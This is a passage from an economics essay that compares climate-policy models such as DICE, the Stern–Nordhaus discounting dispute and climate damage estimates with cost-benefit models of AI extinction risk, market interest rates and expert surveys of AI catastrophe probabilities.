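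That last figure is far below Jones's 4.9 per cent for the same growth and risk aversion, mostly because Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value of life into their formula raises the acceptable risk to about 4 per cent. A planner would still refuse AI at the 5 or 10 per cent risk that researchers estimate, but the case for refusing it at almost any risk depends on an implausible value of life.

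### What the models take from DICE

All these models copy DICE's basic method of choosing the policy with the highest discounted utility. But DICE models the physical steps between policy and harm, while Jones relates spending to the probability of extinction in a single equation. He called the yearly risks in his 2024 paper "completely made up". Pindyck said much the same of damage functions, but Jones was describing his own numbers, and he showed how much the answer changes with them.

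The AI models include deaths directly, whereas DICE converts any deaths into a percentage of lost output. The AI models also include very large gains from taking the risk, such as multiplied incomes or doubled lifespans. In DICE, burning more coal makes people only slightly richer.

Growth is a reason to go slowly on climate policy in DICE, but these changes make it a reason for caution in Jones's models, because richer people gain less from more consumption and lose more by dying. Higher risk aversion therefore usually weakens the case for cutting emissions and strengthens the case for AI safety.

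In a talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023), Jones said that AI risk resembles climate risk because both have fat tails, but his models don't need a fat tail. They assign death a utility of zero, so each person's loss from extinction is finite, and the infinite losses of Weitzman's dismal theorem cannot arise.

Unlike Jones's models, DICE also yields a price. Jones suggests taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety. He proposes a tax of perhaps ten times the chip's price, rather than 10 per cent, but only as an illustration. Nobody has calculated the harm done by one more chip the way Nordhaus calculated the harm done by one more tonne of emissions.

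### Whose lives and whose gains

A model with one representative person cannot show who gains from AI and who only bears the risk. Under Jones's formula, with risk aversion of 2, an average American would accept a risk of 4.9 per cent, someone who consumes a fifth as much would accept 27 per cent, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept 2.4 per cent. These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows by 10 per cent a year. A worker whose income grew no faster with AI would have no reason to accept any risk, unless AI also made lives longer or safer.

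Jones raises part of this problem himself. He told SIEPR, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more, because extra income is worth more to them. He says his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats 33 per cent as advice, but it doesn't address consent. If a few companies take the gamble, they impose it on people who would have refused and on children who cannot be asked. A planner who maximizes total welfare would let them if the winners' expected gains were large enough.

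Growiec and Prettner add that company leaders might take the gamble alone, or feel that their competitors force them to. They suggest reading the logarithmic case as describing a world where such people have influence, and the case with higher risk aversion as describing one where they do not. On that reading, the high cutoff is a forecast of how much risk humanity may end up taking, not how much it should take.

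Another weak point is that Jones judges a risk of extinction using the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from small risks. He partly allows for this by using a curved utility function, so that each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. He also tries values of life from $5 million to $15 million, and argues that $10 million is conservative because it leaves out how good life might be after AI succeeds.

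None of these models gives extra weight to everyone dying at once. In Jones's models, a certainty that a tenth of humanity will die is exactly as bad as a 10 per cent chance that everyone will, because each person faces the same risk either way. He admits that many people feel otherwise and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner cite work by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should have made people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to the same risk spread across individuals. If so, estimates based on wages for dangerous jobs understate what people would pay to prevent extinction.

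Another objection, from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that Jones and others take for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would hurt people. Jones can easily answer this, since anyone who thinks such a system might be harmless can enter a lower probability of harm in the model.

Jones's 2025 baseline gives future generations no weight, which he defends as a way of showing that even selfish people should spend a great deal. That defence works if the risk is 5 or 10 per cent. But at 1 per cent, once the cost covers all ten years, selfish people would spend nothing under his baseline assumptions. If they also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, they would spend about 5 per cent of GDP. At a 1 per cent risk, then, whether to spend anything depends on how much weight future generations get, an ethical choice Jones hoped to avoid.

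Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans. A planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction, because every later generation would also gain the extra years. This planner values a second century of life for one person as much as a whole life for someone who would otherwise never be born, and many people who worry about extinction would reject that.

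*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that expecting extinction can also weaken the motive to prevent it. People who doubt that humanity will be around in fifty years have less reason to invest in anything whose benefits would arrive then, including safety.

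## How much the discount rate decides

Climate economists have argued about discounting for decades because a small difference in the yearly rate greatly changes the present value of damage a century away. Models of AI catastrophe also discount the future, but the danger in them may be only ten years away.

### Ramsey's formula

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, asked how much a nation should save for its descendants. Economists still use the formula that came out of that work. In it, an extra dollar for future people counts for less than an extra dollar today, because they live later and because they will probably be richer and so need it less.

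In the standard utility formula, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. From today's point of view, an extra dollar in year t is therefore worth

e^(−ρt) × c^(−γ)

where ρ (rho) is pure time preference and γ is risk aversion. The first part shrinks by ρ a year. If consumption grows at rate g, the second part shrinks by γ times g a year. The discount rate, r, is the sum:

r = ρ + γg

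If growth is 2 per cent and risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar loses about 4 per cent of its value each year, even with no pure time preference.

The Stern Review's values give a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus's values at the time give 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per cent. A harm 100 years away keeps about 25 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate and about 0.5 per cent at Nordhaus's. The table starts from Stern's values and changes one at a time.

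| Values | Discount rate | Weight of a harm 100 years away | Weight of a harm 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | 25% | 87% |
| Growth of 2% | 2.1% | 12% | 81% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 2.7% | 7% | 77% |
| Pure time preference of 1.5% | 2.8% | 6% | 76% |
| All three changes (Nordhaus's) | 5.5% | 0.5% | 59% |

Pure time preference explains only about a third of the gap between the two rates, although it got most of the attention. Risk aversion and growth explain the rest.

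### Ethics against market returns

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less just because they are later, and Stern agrees. Stern points out that with a pure time preference of 2 per cent, a person born in 1995 counts for about half as much as one born in 1960. He has heard only one argument with any force for such discounting, that people naturally care more about those close to them, and he doesn't think it is very relevant when the survival of the planet is at stake.

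Nordhaus starts from what investments earn. A dollar that earns 5.5 per cent a year grows to about $211 in a century. A dollar spent on a climate project that returns 1.4 per cent a year prevents about $4 of damage at the end of that century. The project passes Stern's test, but people then would rather have the $211.

Nordhaus also showed that a very low discount rate can justify large sacrifices today to prevent small losses far in the future. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.1 per cent of consumption every year from 2200 onwards. With the Stern Review's parameter values, people today should give up 56 per cent of a year's consumption to remove it. Raising only the pure time preference, to 1.5 per cent, reduces that figure to less than 0.5 per cent.

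Stern replies that market returns reflect how households borrow and lend for themselves, over three or four decades at most, while climate policy is about what a whole society owes to people who can't take part in any market. There is also no single market rate. When he wrote in 2008, inflation-linked government bonds paid about 1.5 per cent over long periods and shares earned 6 or 7 per cent. He thinks the bond rate is closer to the right one, because people would pay for climate policy mostly by consuming less, not by investing less. Even the $211 might not buy much protection a century from now if nature has become scarce and expensive to restore.

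Critics also said that Stern's values would require people to save far more than they do. In the simplest growth model, with no technical progress and no pure time preference, the best savings rate is 1 divided by risk aversion, so people with risk aversion of 1 would save everything. Stern answers with a more realistic model, in which the best rate is between 19 and 29 per cent if risk aversion is 2. But with the Review's own value of 1, the long-run savings rate in the same model would be more than a third, higher than in most rich countries.

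Nordhaus's choice of 2 for risk aversion also has awkward consequences. If one person consumes five times as much as another, it makes an extra dollar worth 25 times as much to the poorer one. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then be worthwhile even if nearly 96 per cent of it were lost in the process. Few governments act as if they believed this, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis values everyone's dollar equally.

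Nordhaus has the better argument about how to help future people, since the same money would help them more in a project that returns 5.5 per cent than in one that returns 1.4. But his comparison works only if somebody invests the money and passes on the proceeds. Stern is more convincing on how much to help them, which we can't work out from market returns.

### Falling rates and the Drupp survey

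Economists later found a reason to use lower rates for the distant future without first settling the ethics. Weitzman showed in 1998 that if nobody knows the right rate, economists should average the weights that the possible rates give a future harm, not the rates themselves. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent for ever. A harm in 100 years keeps 37 per cent of its weight at the lower rate and 0.8 per cent at the higher, which average 19 per cent. At the average rate of 3 per cent, it would keep only 5 per cent. The single rate equivalent to averaging the weights is 2.8 per cent for a harm 10 years away, 1.7 per cent for one 100 years away and 1.2 per cent for one 300 years away. It falls because the weight at 5 per cent soon adds almost nothing to the average.

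Christian Gollier objected that averaging what an investment will be worth in the future, instead of what a future sum is worth now, makes the discount rate rise with time. He and Weitzman later agreed that the rate should fall with time if the calculation includes how people adjust their consumption. In 2013 thirteen economists, including Nordhaus, Weitzman and Pindyck, wrote in *Science* that the theoretical arguments for a declining rate were compelling, but they were less sure how to estimate one.

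In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of more than 200 economists who had written about discounting. Their recommended rates for long-term public projects ran from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. More than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable, and more than nine in ten could accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5 per cent, much nearer to Stern's value than to Nordhaus's. But the economists agreed more on the discount rate than on how to derive it, since most recommended a rate different from the one Ramsey's formula gives with their own values for its inputs.

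At 2 per cent, a harm 100 years away keeps 14 per cent of its weight, which is over half of what it keeps at Stern's rate and nearly thirty times what it keeps at Nordhaus's. The agreement still leaves plenty to argue about, because the weight is 37 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent and 5 per cent at a rate of 3. That is roughly a sevenfold difference, down from a fiftyfold difference between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's.

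### When the harm is ten years away

If an AI catastrophe came in ten years, discounting would leave the harm with 87 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate and 59 per cent at Nordhaus's. A policy that easily passed a cost-benefit test at one rate would usually pass at the other.

Even this overstates the gap when the harm is death. The growth term in Ramsey's formula discounts an extra dollar because richer people need it less, but being richer doesn't make people need their lives less. Extinction removes all of a future year's utility, so only pure time preference applies. Utility ten years from now then gets 99 per cent of the weight of utility today with Stern's value, and 86 per cent with Nordhaus's.

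The choice of pure time preference has little effect on Jones's spending model. He uses a rate of about 1 per cent, and people in his baseline would pay 61 per cent of a year's GDP to remove the avoidable part of the risk. If the value of a life is held fixed, they would pay 67 per cent with Stern's rate and 58 per cent with Nordhaus's. By comparison, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 in his earlier model cuts the largest risk people would accept from about a third to a few per cent.

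So economists probably won't repeat their climate dispute over discounting if the danger from AI is close and only people now alive count, but the dispute returns once future generations count. Suppose that everyone alive has 40 years left, and that without a catastrophe humanity would continue at its present size and level of wellbeing. Including future generations then roughly doubles the loss from extinction if the rate of pure time preference is 1.5 per cent, and multiplies it by about 25 if the rate is 0.1 per cent. Jones's baseline leaves future generations out, but an economist who includes them has to choose a rate.

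The dispute over the discount rate would also matter again if the danger were further off. A harm 50 years away keeps 50 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate and 7 per cent at Nordhaus's. Economists have tended to expect advanced AI later than the people who build it do. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070. AI has advanced quickly since then, but an economist who still expects a long wait has more reason to care about the discount rate.

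### Extinction as a reason to discount

Stern's 0.1 per cent represents the annual chance that some outside event wipes out humanity, not impatience. It implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of extinction per century, which he admits looks large. For most projects this is a sensible reason to discount later benefits, since a sea wall, for example, would protect nobody after extinction.

The same reasoning goes wrong when the policy could change the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is 0.1 per cent every year and there is no other reason to discount. Humanity can then expect about 1,000 more years. A policy that halved the risk would add another 1,000, which would be extremely valuable. An economist who had built a fixed 0.1 per cent into the discount rate would miss that gain.

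With AI the mistake could be larger. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade is about 1 per cent a year, ten times Stern's figure. If economists added that to the discount rate, everything after the decade would lose a tenth of its value, including the benefits of safety research. The danger would then count as a reason to spend less on preventing it. Jones avoids this by making AI risk depend on how much people spend to reduce it. Risks that this spending doesn't affect, such as asteroids, would go into the discount factor.

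### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Ramsey's formula can also describe how people behave. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether people expect the AI to enrich everyone or kill them. They concluded from the low real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

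Faster growth can greatly raise the predicted real interest rate. With logarithmic utility and a pure time preference of 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent gives a real interest rate of 2 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rate makes those profits worth less today, and extinction would make every share worthless.

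Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth in two ways. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that when expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, or about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The forecasts also changed only slightly between surveys, so the data include nothing close to a jump to 30 per cent growth.

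The evidence on how life expectancy affects saving and education comes from individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Neither study shows what people would do if their whole society expected to die together.

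Even if the theory is right, interest rates cannot reveal much about a small chance of catastrophe. Consider a bond that pays out in T years, and let p be the chance of either extinction or a boom before then. At worst the bond is worth nothing in those futures, and it keeps its value in the others, so its price cannot fall by more than the fraction p. The most that the yearly interest rate can rise is therefore about

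−ln(1 − p) / T

A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years can add about 1 percentage point to the ten-year interest rate, and a 50 per cent chance can add about 7. The low rates of early 2023 were good evidence that investors were not confident that transformative AI would arrive soon. But they were weak evidence against the 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction that AI researchers give, because its effect would have been easy to miss among everything else that moves rates.

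### Why rates might not rise at all

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people who save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Philip Trammell has shown that extra money can stay just as valuable if growth brings new kinds of goods rather than only more of the old ones. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040, for example, has good reason to save for it. Uncertainty can also push rates down, because people save more when they might end up poorer.

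AI might also enrich some people and impoverish others. The economist Caleb Maresca models this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. If the people who buy safe bonds live mainly on wages and expect AI to take their jobs, they will want to save more however fast the economy grows. But Maresca had earlier found large increases in interest rates in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where a household's share of the AI labour depends on how much wealth it holds when the technology arrives. Economists therefore need to know who expects to gain from AI before they can infer beliefs about it from interest rates.

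Prices may never fully reflect fears of extinction, because a trader who expects extinction can profit from betting against bonds only if other investors become frightened in time.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which leading companies released new models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, whereas Chow and colleagues predict that yields rise when people expect it sooner.

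In a simple version of the theory, such a fall means that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by almost 3 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. The gains from AI may go to rich people who save most of them, or faster growth may make American government debt safer. But safer debt should have lowered the price of insurance against an American default, and that price did not fall. With so few releases, dropping two or three well-chosen ones can make the result statistically insignificant. Still, if the pattern is real, investors do respond to AI news, and low interest rates don't prove that they expect little from AI.

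### What rates have done since

Since then real rates have risen a lot. The American ten-year real yield was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that it climbed from 2.63 to 2.92 per cent in ten days in November 2026, and Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gives 2.95 per cent for early December. Ordinary yields have risen too, and Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed in September that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February came from the real part rather than inflation.

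If nothing but AI had changed since 2022, the rise of about 1.3 points could mean that investors now see at least a 12 per cent chance of extinction or a boom within ten years. With logarithmic utility, it could equally mean that they expect growth to be 1.3 points faster, which would be very good but far below 30 per cent.

But much else has changed. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that the largest technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the American government was on course to borrow $1.9 trillion. Central banks have also stopped buying bonds. When companies borrow to build data centres, AI raises interest rates through a different mechanism from the one Chow and colleagues describe. It only requires companies to expect profits, whether or not households expect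 AI to make them rich or kill them.

Others see the rise in yields as a sign of growth. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thinks investors may expect AI to make the economy much more productive. In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, Klein (2026) prefers the simpler explanation that traders are becoming confident that years of weak growth are over. He considers rates still low because incomes and spending were rising by about 7 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. The level of rates fits his explanation at least as well as one about transformative AI.

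The rise also affects the older debate about climate. In 2008 Stern could point to government bonds paying 1.5 per cent as evidence that even a market rate might be low. If that rate lasted for a century, a harm 100 years away would count for 23 per cent as much as the same harm today. At 2.95 per cent it would count for about 5 per cent as much. Economists who follow the market would therefore give the distant future much less weight in 2026 than in 2008, although the ethics had not changed. The problem is worse for AI policy, because if some of the rise came from fear of extinction, using the market rate would again treat the danger as a reason to do less about it. Economists would need to remove that part of the rise first, but hopes of rapid growth also raise rates, and nobody knows how to separate the two effects.

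## Whether the damage can be estimated

Discounting sets how much weight a future loss gets, but economists still have to estimate the loss. They have tried to estimate the losses from climate change for more than thirty years, using surveys of experts, summaries of each other's studies and, more recently, weather records. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, so the people who model them depend mostly on expert opinion and assumption.

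### Two damage curves

In DICE-2016, the share of output lost to T degrees of warming is

Ω = 0.00236 × T²

Nordhaus fitted this curve to published studies and added 25 per cent for harms the studies leave out. In 2012 Weitzman proposed another formula:

Ω = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The squared term nearly reproduces Nordhaus's curve. The term with exponent 6.754 is tiny at low temperatures but grows very fast above 3°C.

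| Warming | Output lost, DICE-2016 | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.53% | 0.54% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 50% |

Weitzman chose his numbers so that output would fall by half at 6°C and by 99 per cent at 12°C. Both figures were guesses, but he thought the squared curve gave implausibly small losses at those temperatures.

At roughly 1.5°C, the warming so far, the two curves differ by about 0.01 per cent of output. World growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, a hundred times as much, so past data can't show which curve is right. The curves differ enough to test only at around 4°C, and by then it would be too late to decide whether to let the world get that hot.

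### The 1994 survey and the summaries that followed

With so little data, Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts, about half of them economists, for *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994). For 3°C of warming by 2090, their median estimate was a loss of 1.9 per cent of output and the average was 3.6 per cent. For 6°C by the same year, the median was 5.5 per cent and the average 10.4 per cent, with estimates ranging from under 1 per cent to 62 per cent.

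The natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as the mainstream economists did. One of them marvelled that anyone could estimate economic harm from a single average temperature. The ratio is rough because the survey included only a handful of natural scientists. The split makes sense, since economists knew how well businesses adapt to change, while natural scientists knew how much else would change along with the temperature. Nordhaus later used the survey's answers about catastrophe in his models, so early climate damage estimates also rested partly on opinion.

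Economists then began to combine published estimates. In 2009, Richard Tol gathered fourteen of them in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and fitted a curve that showed modest warming making the world better off. Readers later noticed that some of the estimates were missing their minus signs, so losses appeared as gains. The journal printed corrections in 2014 and 2015. With the signs restored, only one of the fourteen estimates, Tol's own, showed a clear gain from warming.

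Nordhaus had meanwhile used Tol's summary to set the damage curve in the 2013 version of DICE. When he and Andrew Moffat returned to the original studies, the damage coefficient fell slightly, from 0.00267 to 0.00236. The missing signs therefore did more to support the idea that a little warming is beneficial than to lower the damage in DICE.

In *Few and Not So Far Between* (2017), Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner found a more serious fault in the published estimates. Many were not independent, because researchers had updated their own earlier figures or borrowed someone else's. If one researcher publishes an estimate of 1.5 per cent three times and three others each publish 6 per cent once, the six publications average 3.75 per cent, but the four researchers' estimates average almost 4.9. After removing duplicates and allowing for differences in what the studies covered, Howard and Sterner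 estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 7 to 8 per cent, or 9 to 10 per cent with catastrophic risks included. That is around four times the figure in DICE-2016.

### Evidence from the weather

In *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (2015), Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated the damage without using expert opinion. They compared each of 166 countries with itself in hotter and cooler years between 1960 and 2010. Economies did best at an average temperature of about 13°C and increasingly badly above it. Burke and colleagues projected that if emissions continued unchecked, world income in 2100 would be about 23 per cent lower than without warming.

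That projection depends on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth. Suppose a year that is 1°C hotter than usual reduces output by 1 per cent. If heat affects only the level, output recovers when the temperature returns to normal, and permanent warming of 1°C keeps output 1 per cent lower than it would have been. If heat slows growth, the economy loses another 1 per cent every year it stays warm, and after 80 years it is 55 per cent smaller than it would have been without the warming. Burke and colleagues assumed that the effect on growth persists.

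Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 versions of this kind of model in *The GDP-temperature relationship* (2021). Many predicted data they had not been fitted to about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect, so fifty years of data from most of the world's countries still left the choice of model largely to the modeller. Among the best performers, those with growth effects gave results ranging from a loss of 84 per cent of output by 2100 to a gain of 359 per cent, while those with level effects clustered around losses of 1 to 3 per cent, close to DICE.

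Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow have since found that a hot year harms an economy for years but not permanently, because countries share technology and so their incomes can't diverge indefinitely. Their projected losses are three to five times as large as those from level effects, and a quarter to a half as large as those from permanent growth effects.

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig think most of these studies should have used global temperature instead of each country's own. Storms and droughts depend more on how warm the whole planet is than on local temperature. In a 2024 working paper they estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by 12 per cent, and a later version raised this to more than 20 per cent. But they had only about sixty observations, because each year gives one global temperature. They tried to allow for oil shocks and recessions that happened to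 fall in warm years, which is hard to do with so few observations.

### A retraction in *Nature*

In April 2024 *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. They used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions, which gave them far more observations than a comparison of countries would have. They concluded that the world was already committed to a 19 per cent loss of income by 2049 whatever happened to emissions, with a likely range of 11 to 29 per cent. They projected a 62 per cent loss in 2100 if emissions stayed high.

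Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Hsiang then found that much of that last figure came from Uzbekistan, whose regional output data contained implausible swings in the late 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 to 23 per cent. Christof Schötz separately pointed out that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so the 1,600 regions contain much less information than 1,600 independent ones would.

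Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed their method to deal with both problems. Their new estimate of the loss by 2049 was 17 per cent, with a range of 6 to 31. They accepted that the changes were too large for a correction and retracted the article in December 2025.

The central estimate for 2049 hardly moved, so the retraction is not evidence that the damage is small. It is better evidence that such projections are fragile after mid-century, when a few bad numbers from one country could nearly triple the result. Because the data was public, outsiders could rerun the calculation, leave out one country at a time and find the fault.

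| Estimate | Output or income lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 2.1% | at 3°C |
| DICE-2023 | 3.1% | at 3°C |
| Howard and Sterner | 7–8%, or 9–10% with catastrophic risks | at 3°C |
| Kotz and colleagues, revised | 17% | in 2049 |
| Burke and colleagues | 23% | in 2100, with unchecked emissions |
| Bilal and Känzig | over 20% | for each 1°C, in the long run |

Estimates have mostly risen since 1994, towards what the natural scientists in Nordhaus's survey expected, but they have not converged. Extending Bilal and Känzig's figure to 3°C gives a loss of about half of output, more than twenty times the loss in DICE-2016. The studies based on weather records can measure only the effects of events that happened during the period recorded, so they leave out the collapse of an ice sheet.

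### Asking AI researchers

A model of AI catastrophe needs at least two numbers in place of a climate damage function: the probability of catastrophe and the amount by which safety spending lowers it. Jones assumed values for both. People who want a firmer estimate of the probability usually turn to surveys.

The best-known survey is the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers to the survey's general question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5 per cent and the average 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

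The amount of safety spending that is justified depends heavily on whether the risk is taken from the median or the average of respondents' estimates. With Jones's baseline assumptions and all ten years of cost counted, the median of 5 per cent justifies spending 8.3 per cent of GDP, while the average of 16 per cent justifies about a fifth. Under expected utility theory, the average is appropriate if every respondent is equally likely to be right, but a minority with very high estimates then largely determines the answer.

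According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and the organisers tried to avoid overrepresenting people with strong views. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey that seems to point the other way. It asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and the results suggest that they aren't concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 per cent. The two results are also compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about something more likely. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the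 most advanced systems. Modellers can't turn that finding into a probability, though it is useful to politicians.

Wording can greatly change the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of human-level machine intelligence, the median date moved by more than 69 years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, but few have much practice estimating the chance of extinction.

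Public statements by people who work on AI are harder still to use. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 per cent but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates differ in their time frames and conditions, so averaging them would make no more sense than averaging climate losses at different levels of warming.

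Kauk also put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers varied less than those of human experts, but 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published. Treating their answers as 241 new estimates would repeat, on a larger scale, the double counting that Howard and Sterner found in climate studies.

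### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels ask more precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
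|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. In the rapid case, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 15 per cent, so AI would account for most of the danger.

These answers come closer than the earlier surveys to estimating what a policy could achieve. Suppose that a government could choose the slow case and that the catastrophe would kill exactly a tenth of humanity. Choosing the slow case would lower each person's risk of death by 2050 by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $40,000 a person at $10 million a life. This figure leaves out what people would lose by getting the benefits of AI later, and it assumes that speed itself causes the extra danger. The forecasters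 think it does, because policy and society would have less time to adapt, but they compared two possible worlds, not the same world with and without a particular law.

Nordhaus asked economists and natural scientists the same question about climate catastrophe, but nobody seems to have done this with economists and AI researchers for AI. The nearest equivalent is a 2022 tournament, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Institute, that brought together experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments, but hardly changed their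 estimates.

A gap of six or eight times is smaller than the gap of 20 to 30 times in 1994. But being an AI researcher predicts someone's answer much less well than being a natural scientist did in 1994, because AI researchers' answers range from zero to more than 70 per cent. If economists deferred to the experts, as their critics wish they had done on climate, they would still have to decide which experts to follow.

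### Who has been too cautious

Forecasts of AI progress can be scored, unlike forecasts of extinction. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025, so both groups were too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Economists expected it later than the researchers did, so they will probably have to revise their forecasts more.

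The tournament gives little support for the view that the people with the higher estimates of catastrophe are right. The Institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much existential risk they saw. The fact that forecasters underestimated AI progress is a good reason to expect powerful systems sooner. It is weaker evidence about whether those systems will kill anyone, because that depends on how well people can control them.

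Experts and superforecasters now give similar estimates for less extreme harms. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public gave 35 per cent.

### An integrated assessment model without damage

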